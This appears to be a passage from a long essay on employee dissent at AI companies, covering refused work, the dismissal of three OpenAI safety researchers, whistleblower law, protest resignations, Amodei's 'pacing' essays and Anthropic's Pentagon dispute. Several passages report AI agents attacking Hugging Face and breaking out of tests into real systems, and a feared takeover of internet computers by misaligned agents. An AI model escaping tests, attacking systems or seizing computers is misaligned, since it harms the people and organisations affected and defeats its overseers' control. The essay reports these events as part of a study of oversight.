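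Few documented cases show whether refusing work changes what a company does, but one from Google is encouraging. In June 2018, Bloomberg reported that a group of influential engineers in Google's cloud division had refused to build an "air gap", a security feature that isolates a customer's data from other networks and would have helped the company win sensitive military contracts. An executive told staff that the feature would be postponed. The engineers had specialised skills and refused one clearly defined task while thousands of colleagues were already protesting against Project Maven. Google later developed air-gapped cloud systems, so the refusal delayed the work but did not stop it.

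Open refusal seems most useful against a specific project that would struggle without the people refusing. Someone who could quickly be replaced on the task, or who objects to everything the company does, will probably send a clearer message by leaving. An employee can also refuse first and resign if the company sidelines them. In that case it helps to refuse in writing, so that managers can't later describe the refusal as poor performance.

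### Three dismissals at OpenAI

In autumn 2026, OpenAI dismissed three people who worked on safety: Tomek Korbak, Mikita Balesni and Jasmine Wang. Korbak and Balesni had worked on its investigation of the Hugging Face hack, and Korbak was the technical contact for METR, which OpenAI had asked to examine the incident. According to a letter the three later wrote, Wang had coined the term "pacing" for the kind of slowdown that the July letter demanded.

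OpenAI dismissed the three researchers on Thursday 1 October, according to the Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Fires Three Safety Researchers Over Signal Chats* (2026). CBS News' *OpenAI parts ways with 3 researchers it says mishandled sensitive information* (2026) shows that the company confirmed their departure that day, and Axios mentioned it the next morning. Some confusion about the date arose from coverage of the public argument that followed. The three published their letter on 8 October, and OpenAI defended the dismissals in a post on 9 October. An Associated Press story that day, carried as ABC News' *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026), began with this post, so a reader could easily think the dismissals were new. But CBS News' *OpenAI defends firing AI safety researchers over alleged "breach of trust"* (2026) quotes OpenAI as writing that it parted ways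 with the three "last week".

OpenAI said the three had repeatedly broken clear rules on handling sensitive information, and that the violations went beyond their contact with an outside evaluator, but it did not publish details. "We do not terminate employees for raising concerns," a research leader wrote in an internal memo that the company gave to NPR. The company also said it agreed with the recommendations in the researchers' letter, which included keeping its commitment to outside evaluators and preserving people's ability to monitor what its models do.

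The three described what managers had told them, as Forlini (2026), in *Controversy swirls at OpenAI over 'abrupt' firing of safety team members*, reported:

- Korbak said the only reason he heard was the way he had communicated with METR. He had nothing in writing, and said that talking to METR was his job.
- Wang said OpenAI had accused her of opening an executive's email. She said the company had given her access for recruiting and that she had asked the IT department to remove it when she no longer needed it.

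Balesni said OpenAI accused him in his exit call of speaking too much to outside safety organisations. He denied sharing any of the company's intellectual property and called the stated reason a pretext.

Later in October, the *Wall Street Journal*, as relayed by the Free Press Journal, reported that OpenAI had been looking for the source of a September article about the design of its Astra model. Its security staff asked the three to unlock their personal phones and show their chats on Signal, an encrypted messaging app. The staff reportedly found disappearing messages switched on in chats with Ryan Greenblatt, then a researcher at the AI safety organisation Redwood Research. The three deny leaking the information in the article.

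The chats make OpenAI's suspicion easier to understand, but they don't show that anyone shared secrets, and messages that have disappeared can't prove it either way. Both accounts could be partly true, since managers may have enforced a real rule more harshly against people whose campaigning annoyed them. The best test would be to compare how OpenAI treated these employees with how it treated others who made similar mistakes with information but had not pushed for outside scrutiny. The company has not published anything that would allow this comparison.

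Whatever the reason, the dismissals may have made others more cautious. The three said their former colleagues had become afraid to speak. In Granovetter's terms, employees who don't know why a colleague was dismissed may raise their thresholds, even if the company never meant to frighten them. The researchers also feared that OpenAI would use the affair to end its work with METR, but so far it has not. In November the company announced an agreement that lets METR and three other organisations assess it from within.

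On 29 October, 20 Democrats in the House of Representatives asked Altman to promise that OpenAI would not dismiss whistleblowers who share safety information. They also wanted the company to keep its pause on its most capable models until independent oversight was in place. They sent 11 sets of questions, due by 13 November, including whether OpenAI had dismissed anyone else for raising safety concerns or talking to safety groups (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI whistleblowers and 'a slew of cybersecurity incidents'*). As members of the minority party, they could not compel an answer.

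Their letter also gave an example of voice failing. Citing the *New York Times*, the lawmakers wrote that two employees had warned executives months before the Hugging Face hack that OpenAI was not properly monitoring its newest models during tests. The executives reportedly replied that testing had to move quickly so that the models could ship on time. If this is accurate, the employees raised the right problem with the right people early enough, but had no means of making the executives act.

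### What the law and unions protect

California, where OpenAI and Anthropic have their headquarters, has the most directly relevant American law. Its Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, in force since January 2026, protects employees whose job is to assess or manage the risk of critical safety incidents. They can report company activities that they reasonably believe pose a specific and substantial danger linked to a catastrophic risk, which the law defines as one that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause over $1 billion in damage. They can also report violations of the act.

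The act protects covered employees who report to the state's attorney general, federal authorities, a manager or a colleague with the power to investigate, but it does not list journalists or outside researchers. So an employee who takes a concern to someone at METR or Redwood Research may have much less protection than one who takes it to the attorney general. Many AI employees also don't work on safety incidents, so the act doesn't cover them, although California's general whistleblower law protects any employee who reports a suspected breach of the law to the government or a manager.

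If an employee shows that a protected report contributed to their dismissal, the company must prove by clear and convincing evidence that it would have dismissed them anyway. Here the employer has to answer the counterfactual question, and a court could demand internal records that the public never sees.

Employees who openly refuse work have weaker legal protection. California law protects those who refuse to take part in illegal activity, but building a dangerous AI model may be legal. The European Union's whistleblower directive now covers reports of breaches of the AI Act, and in some circumstances it also protects people who go public, such as when the authorities have failed to act. Like the California law, it mainly covers disclosing wrongdoing and offers little protection to employees who refuse lawful work.

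American labour law protects employees who act together over pay and working conditions, even without a union. It usually doesn't cover protests about what a company sells, or to whom, unless employees can connect them to their own working conditions. It also generally doesn't protect a "partial strike", in which people refuse some of their duties while still collecting their pay, so coordinated open refusal is risky. Supervisors aren't protected, and they include some of the senior researchers whose departure would hurt a company most.

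Some critics of the industry have proposed a union. In the comments under *Do you work at an AI lab?*, a post that urges employees to quit, one person suggested a strike to demand that companies stop making AI more capable and work on alignment. Another replied that strikers would just lose their jobs for now, and the first answered that media attention would make firing them too embarrassing. But US law may not protect such a strike, because employers have to bargain over wages and conditions but generally not over which products to develop.

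One commenter also worried that a union would put salaries ahead of human survival. That could easily happen, since most members would have joined for ordinary reasons, and OpenAI's staff in 2023 showed how strongly employees can defend a company's commercial future. A union would probably be more useful for protecting individual dissenters. Most American employers can fire people without giving a reason, but union contracts usually require just cause and allow an arbitrator to review the evidence. Under such a contract, OpenAI would have had to tell Korbak exactly what he had said to METR that broke its rules.

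## Resigning in public: what a departure tells outsiders

Outsiders can rarely judge a dispute inside an AI company. OpenAI and the three researchers it dismissed gave conflicting accounts, and nobody without the company's records could tell who was right. A public resignation gives outsiders a little more evidence. They can see that someone has left a well-paid job and can often find out roughly how much money they gave up, but they still have to work out what the departure implies about the company.

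### Why giving something up makes a warning more believable

Anyone can call their employer reckless, including people who don't believe it. Economists call an action a *costly signal* if it is burdensome enough to deter people who lack the quality it is meant to show. Michael Spence developed the idea in *Job Market Signaling* (1973) to explain why employers might value a degree even if students learned nothing useful. Studying is easier for able people, so finishing a degree is evidence of ability.

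Suppose an engineer would lose $500,000 in shares by resigning in protest. If the engineer believes the company may cause a disaster, being able to warn the public might be worth $1 million to them. An engineer who only wants attention might expect to earn $100,000 from speeches and a book. Only the first would resign, so outsiders can infer that someone who resigns is sincere. If speeches and a book paid $600,000, both would resign, and the lost shares would no longer help outsiders tell them apart.

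A sincere person can still be wrong. Suppose outsiders think a sincere engineer's warning has a 30 per cent chance of being true and an insincere one's has a 10 per cent chance. If they are 60 per cent sure that the engineer is sincere, they should give the warning a 0.6 × 0.3 + 0.4 × 0.1 = 22 per cent chance of being true. Learning that the engineer gave up shares by resigning might make them 95 per cent sure, which raises the figure to 0.95 × 0.3 + 0.05 × 0.1 = 29 per cent. A larger sacrifice couldn't raise it above 30 per cent, the figure for an engineer they are certain is sincere. To be more confident in the warning than that, outsiders need evidence about the company itself, such as documents or the word of people who know things the engineer doesn't.

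Axios' *Anthropic insiders warn AI could kill all humans* reports that critics accuse Anthropic and OpenAI of exaggerating the danger of AI to raise their valuations and attract regulation that would favour them. An executive who warns that AI could kill everyone is also advertising a powerful product, but someone who resigns and gives up their shares before saying the same thing has much less to gain from the advertising.

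### How rarely officials resign in protest

In *Resignation in Protest* (1975), the best-known count of public resignations, Edward Weisband and Thomas Franck studied 389 resignations from senior posts in the American government between 1900 and 1970. Only 34 of the officials, or about 9 per cent, protested publicly when they left. The rest left without public protest, including some who strongly disagreed with what the government was doing.

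Those who spoke out usually damaged their careers. Hardly any of them held a comparable government post again, while officials who left quietly were much more likely to return. Weisband and Franck contrasted this with Britain, where resigning in protest was far more common. A British minister who resigns normally keeps a seat in Parliament and can return to office later. Anthony Eden resigned as foreign secretary in 1938 and became prime minister in 1955.

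Judging by these figures, outsiders should not infer much from silence. If nine officials in ten leave quietly whatever they think, a company that nobody has denounced may still have many unhappy former employees. People also seem to protest more when they have less to lose, which makes each protest weaker evidence of strong feeling. AI researchers are probably closer to British ministers than to American officials, because a rival company will often hire them. But nobody seems to have counted how many people leave AI companies over safety without saying so, so we can't tell from the famous resignations how common such worries are.

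### Seven departures from AI companies

| Who left | What they gave up | What they claimed | Who or what confirmed it | What changed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Geoffrey Hinton, Google, May 2023 | A post he held at 75, after a decade at the company | AI might surpass people much sooner than he had thought | Many other scientists shared the worry | No known change at Google |
| Daniel Kokotajlo, OpenAI, April 2024 | He risked shares worth most of his family's wealth | OpenAI would not act responsibly, and its exit terms silenced critics | Leaked company documents confirmed the exit terms | OpenAI dropped the terms |
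| Jan Leike, OpenAI, May 2024 | Joint leadership of a large safety team | Safety had lost out to products | Other departing staff made similar complaints | OpenAI dissolved the team, then set up a safety committee |
| Mrinank Sharma, Anthropic, February 2026 | A senior safety job | Staff faced constant pressure to set aside what mattered most | No senior colleague in public | No known change |
| Zoë Hitzig, OpenAI, February 2026 | A research job | Advertising would tempt OpenAI to exploit what users confide | OpenAI had announced the advertisements | OpenAI kept the advertisements |
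| Caitlin Kalinowski, OpenAI, March 2026 | A senior robotics job | OpenAI agreed to work with the Pentagon before defining the limits | The agreement was public, but OpenAI defended it | OpenAI kept the agreement |
| Jacob Coxon, Anthropic, September 2026 | Shares due to become his in two months | Both companies were racing towards a possible catastrophe | Several serving Anthropic researchers | Disputed |

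Hinton gave up the least relative to his position, and people listened mainly because he had helped to invent the technology. He left so that he could speak freely. Lichtenberg (2026) notes in *Why did this AI doomer moment break the internet* that Hinton put the chance of an AI catastrophe at 10 to 20 per cent. But Hinton also said that Google had acted very responsibly, so outsiders learned from his departure what he thought of AI but almost nothing about his employer.

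Leike did accuse his employer, writing that he had long disagreed with OpenAI's leaders about priorities and that safety had "taken a backseat to shiny products". He and Ilya Sutskever, OpenAI's chief scientist, had led the Superalignment team, which looked for ways to control AI much smarter than people. *Top OpenAI researcher resigns, saying company prioritized ‘shiny products’ over AI safety* (Goldman and Kahn, 2024) reported that the company had dissolved the team and was folding its work into other research. Eleven days after Leike's post, OpenAI announced a new board safety committee. Altman sat on the committee, and OpenAI announced at the same time that it was training its next major model, so it may have wanted the committee regardless of Leike's resignation. Leaving did little harm to Leike's career. He joined Anthropic within the month, according to The Verge's *OpenAI researcher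 who resigned over safety concerns joins Anthropic*.

Kokotajlo's departure produced the clearest change. OpenAI asked departing employees to sign an agreement never to criticise the company, and told them they could lose shares they had already earned if they refused. Kokotajlo refused, although he believed this would cost him about 85 per cent of his family's wealth. In May 2024, the news site Vox revealed the terms and then published company documents that contained them. Altman said he was embarrassed and had not known about the threat to shares. Within a week of the first story, OpenAI was telling former employees that it would not take their shares and was releasing them from the agreements.

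OpenAI had used these terms for years and had no other obvious reason to drop them that week, so the publicity almost certainly made it act. Much of the pressure came from Vox's documents, and Kokotajlo was unusually free to talk because he had not signed. The concession was also easy to make. OpenAI could drop the terms without delaying a product or losing a customer, and keeping them would have alarmed employees who owned shares. The change allowed people who left later to describe what they had seen, though it did not make OpenAI's models any safer.

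The three people who left in early 2026 got less. Sharma, who led research on safeguards at Anthropic, wrote that "the world is in peril" (Semafor, *Anthropic safety researcher quits, warning 'world is in peril'*, 2026), but he did not identify a decision that Anthropic could reverse. Hitzig and Kalinowski did identify decisions that OpenAI could reverse, so vagueness can't explain why it ignored them. Hitzig, an economist, also proposed alternatives in the *New York Times*, such as an independent board with power over how OpenAI used people's conversations. But the advertising and government work they objected to mattered more to OpenAI's business than its exit agreements did.

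Kalinowski also limited her criticism. Michigan Public's *OpenAI robotics leader resigns over concerns about Pentagon AI deal* quotes her as saying that surveillance of Americans without judicial oversight and lethal autonomy without human authorisation "deserved more deliberation than they got". She said she respected Altman and planned to keep working on robotics. OpenAI replied that the agreement ruled out domestic surveillance and autonomous weapons. Her resignation was good evidence that a senior employee thought the process was hasty, but it couldn't show whether the contract's limits would hold.

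### Jacob Coxon leaves Anthropic

Coxon, a 27-year-old British researcher, worked on pretraining, the stage at which a model learns from large amounts of data. On Tuesday 8 September 2026 he announced his resignation in seven posts on X. He wrote that the people building AI really believed it could kill everyone by the end of the decade, and that executives said so more openly in private. He thought that OpenAI's staff had not absorbed what was at stake, and that Anthropic's staff had but believed nobody else would act responsibly, so they had to get there first.

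Stanciuc (2026) explained in *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives* that Coxon thought both companies' safety work was inadequate under such competitive pressure, and that private companies shouldn't decide alone whether to build this kind of AI. He did not accuse either company of faking that work. Coxon told Axios that he had not seen Anthropic compromise safety to stay ahead, but he expected it to do so later because a company under pressure to race has to cut corners. His warning was therefore mostly a prediction about where competition would lead, based on what he had seen of the people and the technology.

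Reports differ on how long Coxon worked at Anthropic. Many gave only his three years at OpenAI and Anthropic combined, which could leave the impression that he knew Anthropic well. In Axios' *Anthropic whistleblower gave up his equity to leave the company*, Coxon says he was there for four months, which means he joined around May. The blogger paddo (2026), in *I Agree With Jacob*, cited a Daily Caller report that he joined in July, and noted that some critics put his stay at six weeks. The *Wall Street Journal*, in a story carried by To Vima, reports only that he left OpenAI "earlier this year". Four months is the best-supported figure, because it comes from Coxon himself and fits his statement that he left two months before his first shares would have vested at six months. Even so, he had far more experience of OpenAI than of Anthropic.

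Coxon didn't yet own any Anthropic shares when he resigned, although some coverage said he had surrendered them. He left two months before he could have owned some, while Anthropic was preparing to sell shares to the public at a valuation of up to $2 trillion. An insincere person would almost certainly have waited. He also said he was leaving the industry, which probably cost him more over a lifetime than the first block of shares. He kept his OpenAI shares, but that is a weak reason to doubt him, since he criticised OpenAI at least as harshly as Anthropic.

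Coxon had also arranged some of the publicity. The *Journal* published its exclusive 18 minutes before his first post, and three accounts that discuss AI policy shared the thread within 15 minutes, according to paddo. *Anthropic Researcher Quits* (Gonzales, 2026) reported that he also spoke to *Wired*. The early attention therefore came partly from people who already agreed with him. Arranging publicity is not unusual for someone who wants people to hear a warning, and it doesn't show that he was insincere.

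By 13 September, Coxon's first post had 169 million views, compared with 6.1 million for Leike's and roughly 1 million for Sharma's. The Associated Press reported that Coxon had reached more than 100 million people overnight, but X counts each time a post appears on a screen, so one person can account for several views.

### The colleagues who agreed

Coxon's most unusual support came from people who still worked at Anthropic. Evan Hubinger, who leads its alignment science team, wrote that "Jacob is correct here" and put the chance that AI would kill all humans within the next decade at more than 10 per cent. He said Anthropic was trying its best but had no plan for aligning superintelligence and was not clearly on track to find one. Samuel Marks, who leads another safety team, added that more senior employees tended to be more worried. A third safety researcher, Joe Benton, called Coxon's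 account "broadly accurate".

These statements are better evidence than the resignation in one respect, because Hubinger's job is to know how well alignment research is going, while Coxon had trained models and had been at the company for only a few months. If Hubinger admits that there is no plan, outsiders no longer have to rely on Coxon for that claim. Hubinger and Marks also risked annoying their employer, and they probably had a financial stake in its success.

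But they did not confirm everything. Coxon wrote about the end of the decade, about four years away, whereas Hubinger's estimate covered ten years. Some coverage mixed up the two periods. Hubinger's figure was also a personal judgement, with no calculation that others could check.

Agreement among three colleagues is also weaker evidence than agreement among three independent witnesses, because colleagues read the same research and talk to one another. Nathan Lambert, an AI researcher who writes the newsletter Interconnects, pressed this point hardest. He thought Coxon was sincere, but that many employees of leading AI companies, especially Anthropic, were out of touch and worked with "a religious energy" that distorted their forecasts. If he is right, someone could give up a fortune over a belief that mostly came from their workplace. But the colleagues' opinions aren't entirely a product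 of Anthropic. *Anthropic researcher resigns, warning that AI companies are "gambling with our lives"* (Nolan, 2026) cites a 2022 survey of machine learning researchers in which the typical respondent gave a 5 per cent chance of extinction or a similarly bad outcome. The figure was 10 per cent when the survey asked specifically about losing control of AI.

### Fear, repetition and the missing remedy

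Lambert thought the episode was bad for the field. Fear is the simplest story to tell, so the public heard the most extreme view of the risks. He considered complete extinction too unlikely to be worth discussing, but he took seriously the danger of AI-assisted attacks on infrastructure or the misuse of biology. He worried that people who want faster progress would now dismiss every safety concern as hysteria. He also doubted that AI would soon improve itself at runaway speed, because people still limit how fast companies can build models and because models remain poor at some kinds of reasoning.

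A reader commented on the article that OpenAI's agents had already escaped human control when they attacked Hugging Face that summer. That is a fair answer to anyone who thinks the danger is purely speculative, but it doesn't show that extinction is likely. Lambert himself thought AI companies were monitoring their models too loosely. He wanted them to be more open so that more outside scientists could study the problem, which would be useful whether he or Coxon is right about extinction.

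Lichtenberg discussed another reason for caution, which Kuran and the legal scholar Cass Sunstein call an "availability cascade". People find a claim more plausible because they keep hearing it, so they repeat it, and others hear it more often. True and false warnings can spread this way equally easily. The number of views is therefore no evidence that Coxon was right, or that his warning was more credible than Sharma's.

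Zvi Mowshowitz instead described the episode as a preference cascade, a sudden release of hidden opinions like the one Kuran had studied in East Germany. Both descriptions could be accurate for different groups. Hubinger and Marks had worked on these dangers for years, so they can't have got their opinions from a viral post. Most people who saw the post had no way to judge it, and many may have been swayed mainly by seeing it everywhere.

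Other critics said Coxon had offered neither proof nor a remedy. In *An ex-Anthropic researcher claims AI could kill us all by 2030*, Forlini (2026) complained that Coxon named no project to stop, no law to pass and no occasion when leaders had ignored a warning. The journalist Taylor Lorenz accused him of "vagueposting" and predicted that the resulting fear would lead to terrible policy. The journalist Ian Krietzberg said Coxon had revealed no private information and so wasn't really blowing the whistle.

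The charge about proof is correct. Coxon published no documents, and his statement that Anthropic had not compromised safety suggests he had no scandal to expose. The charge about remedies is only partly correct. He wrote in his sixth post that the solution might require a temporary ban on making models more capable, and he told the *Journal* that no company could build such AI responsibly without government intervention or a coordinated slowdown. That is a remedy, though he didn't say who would enforce a ban or when it would end. Forlini may be right that more detail would have produced more change. Kokotajlo's case supports her, since the documents left OpenAI little to dispute. But someone whose complaint is about an industry-wide race may have no equivalent document to show.

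### What the summer had already changed

Much of what people later credited to Coxon had begun before he resigned. Within about a week of OpenAI's disclosure about Hugging Face in July, Anthropic announced that its own models had also broken out of tests and entered real computer systems. *Anthropic researcher's resignation sends warning about the dangers of AI development* (Huamani, 2026) reports that both companies paused some evaluations while they added safeguards. Amodei had signed July's "Pacing the Frontier" letter. Two days before Coxon's posts, OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, called for extreme caution and a coordinated slowdown. Some accounts later listed Pachocki among those who had responded to Coxon.

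The public had also become more hostile to the industry for reasons that had little to do with extinction. Several polls found that opposition to data centres became a majority view in February and March 2026. By September, a Reuters/Ipsos survey found that 64 per cent of respondents did not think building them rapidly was good, and 77 per cent worried about higher electricity prices.

Sharma's resignation is a useful comparison because he left the same company only seven months earlier, with a similarly general warning and a more relevant job. If the message alone explained the response, his should have drawn at least as strong a response. The summer's hacks and the change in public opinion probably account for much of the difference. They can't account for all of it, since Coxon also had arranged press coverage, a blunter message and the support of his former colleagues, and one comparison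 can't separate these causes.

Coxon's exit gave those colleagues, who had stayed, an occasion to speak out, and their reply is the consequence that most clearly depended on him. They were answering his posts, and without them Hubinger probably wouldn't have told millions of people that week that Anthropic had no plan for aligning superintelligence.

### Amodei's essay on pacing

Four days after the resignation, Dario Amodei called for slower progress in an essay, *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026). He gave two reasons for changing his mind: AI had been advancing much faster since about the summer because it was helping to build its successors, and the attack on Hugging Face had shown what a group of misaligned agents might do. He feared that within 6 to 12 months such a group could take over computers across the whole internet.

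He proposed three steps:

1. Every frontier AI company would give outside evaluators permanent access similar to an employee's, so that they could check its safety practices and report incidents.
2. Companies in democracies would agree on safety standards and limits on the pace of progress, with government help where competition law stood in the way.
3. Democratic governments would try to reach an agreement with authoritarian ones.

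Anthropic committed itself to the first step at once, without waiting for its competitors.

The next day Amodei told CNN, "I agree with Jacob much more than I disagree with him". Coxon may have affected when the essay appeared or how firmly Amodei worded it, but he probably wasn't the reason Amodei wrote it. Amodei had already said at Davos in January that AI was progressing too fast, and he had signed the July letter. A promise to let outsiders work inside the company would also normally take longer than four days to prepare. Drafts or correspondence with the evaluators from before 8 September could settle the question, but Anthropic hasn't published any.

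Amodei also rejected Coxon's most drastic suggestion, writing in his essay that pacing did not mean halting training or technical progress. paddo concluded that agreeing with Coxon had required no sacrifice from Amodei and changed nothing. That is too harsh, because admitting evaluators gives outsiders a way to catch the company breaking its promises, and Anthropic had begun working with them by November. But a company that admits evaluators can still keep racing. In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, Karpf (2026) objected that the head of the company winning the race should not set its speed, and wanted regulation instead of self-policing.

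Amodei moved further towards regulation in the autumn. *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) proposed laws that would require risk assessments, testing and audits, embedded evaluators, a speed limit on AI that improves itself, and a slower pace at the frontier. He still called a pause "both infeasible and undesirable", because authoritarian states might build the technology first and because he believed that companies could build it safely. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, complained that Amodei asserted this optimism without arguing for it. Amodei and Coxon describe the danger in similar terms, but they disagree mainly about whether companies can manage it, since Coxon no longer trusts any company to do so under competition.

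### What happened in Congress

Politicians reacted to Coxon within two days. Senator Ted Cruz, a Republican who had tried to stop states from regulating AI, called the risk "scary as hell". In Britain, a former Treasury minister called for an international treaty on superintelligence. The week before Coxon resigned, Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar had already introduced a bill to ban superintelligence and pause the development of new models, though some coverage connected it with him.

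For a few days, senators from both parties seemed close to a more moderate bill. On 10 September, Gold (2026) reported in *Bipartisan AI safety bill gains momentum on the Hill* that they might introduce it as early as the following week. Reuters' *US Senators Mull Pact Requiring AI Giants to Prevent Catastrophic Risks* (2026) reported that the senators were considering a "duty of care", under which the commerce secretary could demand proof that AI developers were taking reasonable steps to prevent harm. Stan (2026) noted in *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* that the draft would also have let the government block unsafe models, but would have overridden state AI laws.

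The News International's *Anthropic insider's viral resignation reaches congress* (2026) credited Coxon with bringing Cruz, the Democrat Amy Klobuchar and the Republican leader John Thune together on the legislation, which it treated as an existing bill. That was premature, because a day after reporting the momentum, Gold (2026), in *Disagreements reemerge in bipartisan AI safety talks*, described a dispute over how far the bill should go. The word "reemerge" suggests that the senators had been negotiating for some time and that Coxon didn't start the talks, though he may have hurried them.

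Hallas (2026) wrote in *What you need to know about the AI guardrails debate* that President Trump had mostly dismissed the warnings as fearmongering. Roll Call's *AI threats confront a Congress far from erecting guardrails* (2026) described his opposition as the background to Congress's failure to agree. By 16 September, Everett and Gold (2026), in *Congress' AI safety window is closing*, considered the window to act before the November elections "essentially shut". On 29 September, the same reporters wrote in *Bipartisan AI safety talks stall out in Senate* that the talks had stalled, and it was unclear whether the senators could introduce a bill before the elections. Three weeks after Coxon's posts, the most widely seen resignation in the industry's history had not produced a bipartisan Senate bill.

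Stronger proposals followed after the elections. On 4 December, Hashim, Irwin and Ford (2026), in *The strongest AI bills yet*, counted three serious ones:

- The SAFE AI Act, a discussion draft from Representatives Don Beyer, Sara Jacobs and Celeste Maloy.
- The MONITOR Act, from Senator Adam Schiff, which would require a licence before a company could release an advanced model.
- A revised version of the FRONTIER Act, from Representative Lori Trahan, which is the least prescriptive of the three.

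All three would create a regulator in the Commerce Department to run evaluations and would give the government power to block dangerous models. Unlike the September draft, none would override stronger state laws. None had become law, and one was still a draft.

The White House had moved faster than Congress, telling frontier developers to hire outside safety auditors by 31 December. Hashim and colleagues thought that Schiff's licences would in effect formalise what the Trump administration was already doing. This was a big change from September, but there had also been more security incidents, an agreement to discuss AI with China and an election since then. The sponsors of the December proposals were also not the senators whose talks had briefly gained momentum after Coxon resigned. Coxon may have made strong regulation easier to propose by helping to persuade politicians that the danger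 was real, but nothing on record shows that any of the three proposals would have been missing or weaker if he had stayed at Anthropic.

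## Leaving to build a safer competitor

When Jan Leike resigned from OpenAI in 2024, he didn't leave the industry. He moved to Anthropic, which former OpenAI employees had started three years earlier because they thought they could develop AI more responsibly. People who found such a company have given up on their old employer but still hope to change the industry by competing in it. Their argument has three premises:

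1. Somebody will build the technology whatever the founders do.
2. A careful company at the front of the field can set standards that others follow.
3. The good that those standards do outweighs the harm of adding another competitor.

The first premise is the replaceability argument again. It shows only that a new company does little extra harm, so the case for founding one depends mainly on the other two premises.

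### How OpenAI and Anthropic began

In May 2015 Sam Altman, who then ran the start-up investor Y Combinator, emailed Elon Musk about AI. Altman thought it was almost certainly impossible to stop people from developing it, so it would be "good for someone other than Google to do it first". Google already owned DeepMind and employed many of the best researchers. That December, Altman, Musk and others announced OpenAI as a nonprofit, and Ilya Sutskever left Google to direct its research.

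In its 2018 charter, OpenAI said it feared a race that left no time for safety precautions. It promised to stop competing with any careful project that came close to building human-level AI before it did, and to help that project instead. OpenAI has never publicly invoked this promise. In 2019 it set up a for-profit arm and accepted a $1 billion investment from Microsoft.

Dario Amodei, OpenAI's vice-president of research, left at the end of 2020 and founded Anthropic with his sister Daniela and several colleagues. Gold, Goillandeau and Goldman's *'Gambling with our lives'* describes the founders as employees worried about OpenAI's approach to safety. Amodei has described leaving less as a protest, telling the podcaster Lex Fridman in 2024 that it was "incredibly unproductive to try and argue with someone else's vision" and that people who disagreed should go and pursue their own with colleagues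 they trusted.

Amodei gave up on voice although he had more influence at OpenAI than almost anyone else. Like the Nigerian shippers in Hirschman's example, the people who left were among those who cared most about quality, so OpenAI had fewer such people in later disputes over safety. Nobody can know whether those who left would have won those disputes. Unlike the shippers, they also knew how to build the technology themselves. Several had worked on GPT-3, OpenAI's most powerful model at the time, so their exit gave OpenAI a capable rival.

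### Safety policies that rivals copied

Amodei calls his strategy a "race to the top", in which one company does something responsible and others copy it to avoid looking worse. The best-documented example is Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy of September 2023. It listed dangerous abilities to test for and the safeguards Anthropic would need before training or releasing a model with those abilities. OpenAI published a similar framework that December, and Google DeepMind did so in May 2024. The same month, at a summit in Seoul, 16 companies promised governments they would publish such policies. California now requires large developers to have them.

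Anthropic published its safety policy first, but other companies may have followed for other reasons. The British government had asked leading AI companies to publish their safety policies before a summit in November 2023. The evaluator now called METR had helped develop the idea and advised Anthropic. Without Anthropic, another company would probably have published something similar, perhaps a few months later. Still, Anthropic's example made it harder for rivals to call such a policy impractical.

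These policies required little sacrifice at first, because no model was yet close to the most dangerous levels. Anthropic's dispute with the Pentagon is a harder test of whether a careful company can set standards, since a rival that followed its example could lose a lot of business.

### Anthropic refuses the Pentagon's terms

American defence and intelligence agencies began using Claude in 2024. The Pentagon's terms always prohibited mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare, according to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026). Anthropic couldn't see how the military used Claude and had no technical means of enforcing these contractual limits. The Pentagon seemed content with the arrangement, and in July 2025 it gave Anthropic a two-year agreement.

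That autumn, the Pentagon told Anthropic to remove every restriction and accept "all lawful uses". Anthropic dropped most restrictions but kept those on surveillance and autonomous weapons. Amodei argued that Congress and the courts had not written surveillance law with AI in mind, and that Claude wasn't reliable enough for autonomous warfare. He repeatedly offered to help the Pentagon move to another supplier.

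The same court's *Order Granting Motion for Preliminary Injunction* summarises the Pentagon's position that the military, not a private company, must decide what its AI tools can safely do. This objection is serious because voters can remove a government but not Anthropic's management. However, a supplier that refuses to sell for one purpose leaves the government free to buy elsewhere. The two sides also disagreed about how much control Anthropic wanted. A Pentagon official said Anthropic's leaders had told him the military would have to call them in real time for an exception to the limits. *Anthropic vs DoW 6*, a commentary on the case, quotes sworn testimony that Anthropic had offered a clause disclaiming any veto over lawful military operations.

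At a meeting on 24 February 2026, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth told Amodei that Anthropic's concerns were "understandable" but that many other suppliers had never raised them. He gave the company until 5 p.m. on 27 February to agree. Otherwise he would either declare it a supply-chain risk, a label intended for suppliers that might sabotage military systems, or use the Defense Production Act to compel it to provide Claude without restrictions. The two threats were hard to reconcile, since the first implied that Anthropic was a danger to national security and the second that it was essential.

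Amodei refused in public on 26 February. The next afternoon, President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's products, giving the Pentagon and others up to six months to phase them out. About an hour later, Hegseth announced the designation and barred military contractors from doing any business with the company.

Within hours, Altman announced that OpenAI would put its models on the Pentagon's classified network. He claimed that the agreement contained the limits Anthropic had wanted: no domestic mass surveillance, and human responsibility for the use of force (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026, *Anthropic’s Claude overtakes ChatGPT in App Store as users boycott*). In a memo to his staff that soon leaked, Amodei called OpenAI's safeguards "safety theater". Outsiders can't tell who was right without the full contract. If Altman was, the Pentagon accepted from OpenAI much of what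 it had punished Anthropic for demanding, which suggests that it objected largely to Anthropic's public resistance.

### Two courts disagree

Hegseth had used two laws against Anthropic, so on 9 March the company sued in two courts. In California, Judge Rita Lin suspended the government's measures on 26 March and ruled for Anthropic on most of its claims on 27 August. She found that the government had unlawfully retaliated against the company for criticising it. Her evidence included an email that the Pentagon's negotiator sent Amodei on 4 March, the day after the formal designation, saying that the two sides were "very close". Officials were also discussing how to use Mythos, a newer Anthropic model, which they would be unlikely to do if they thought the company was a saboteur.

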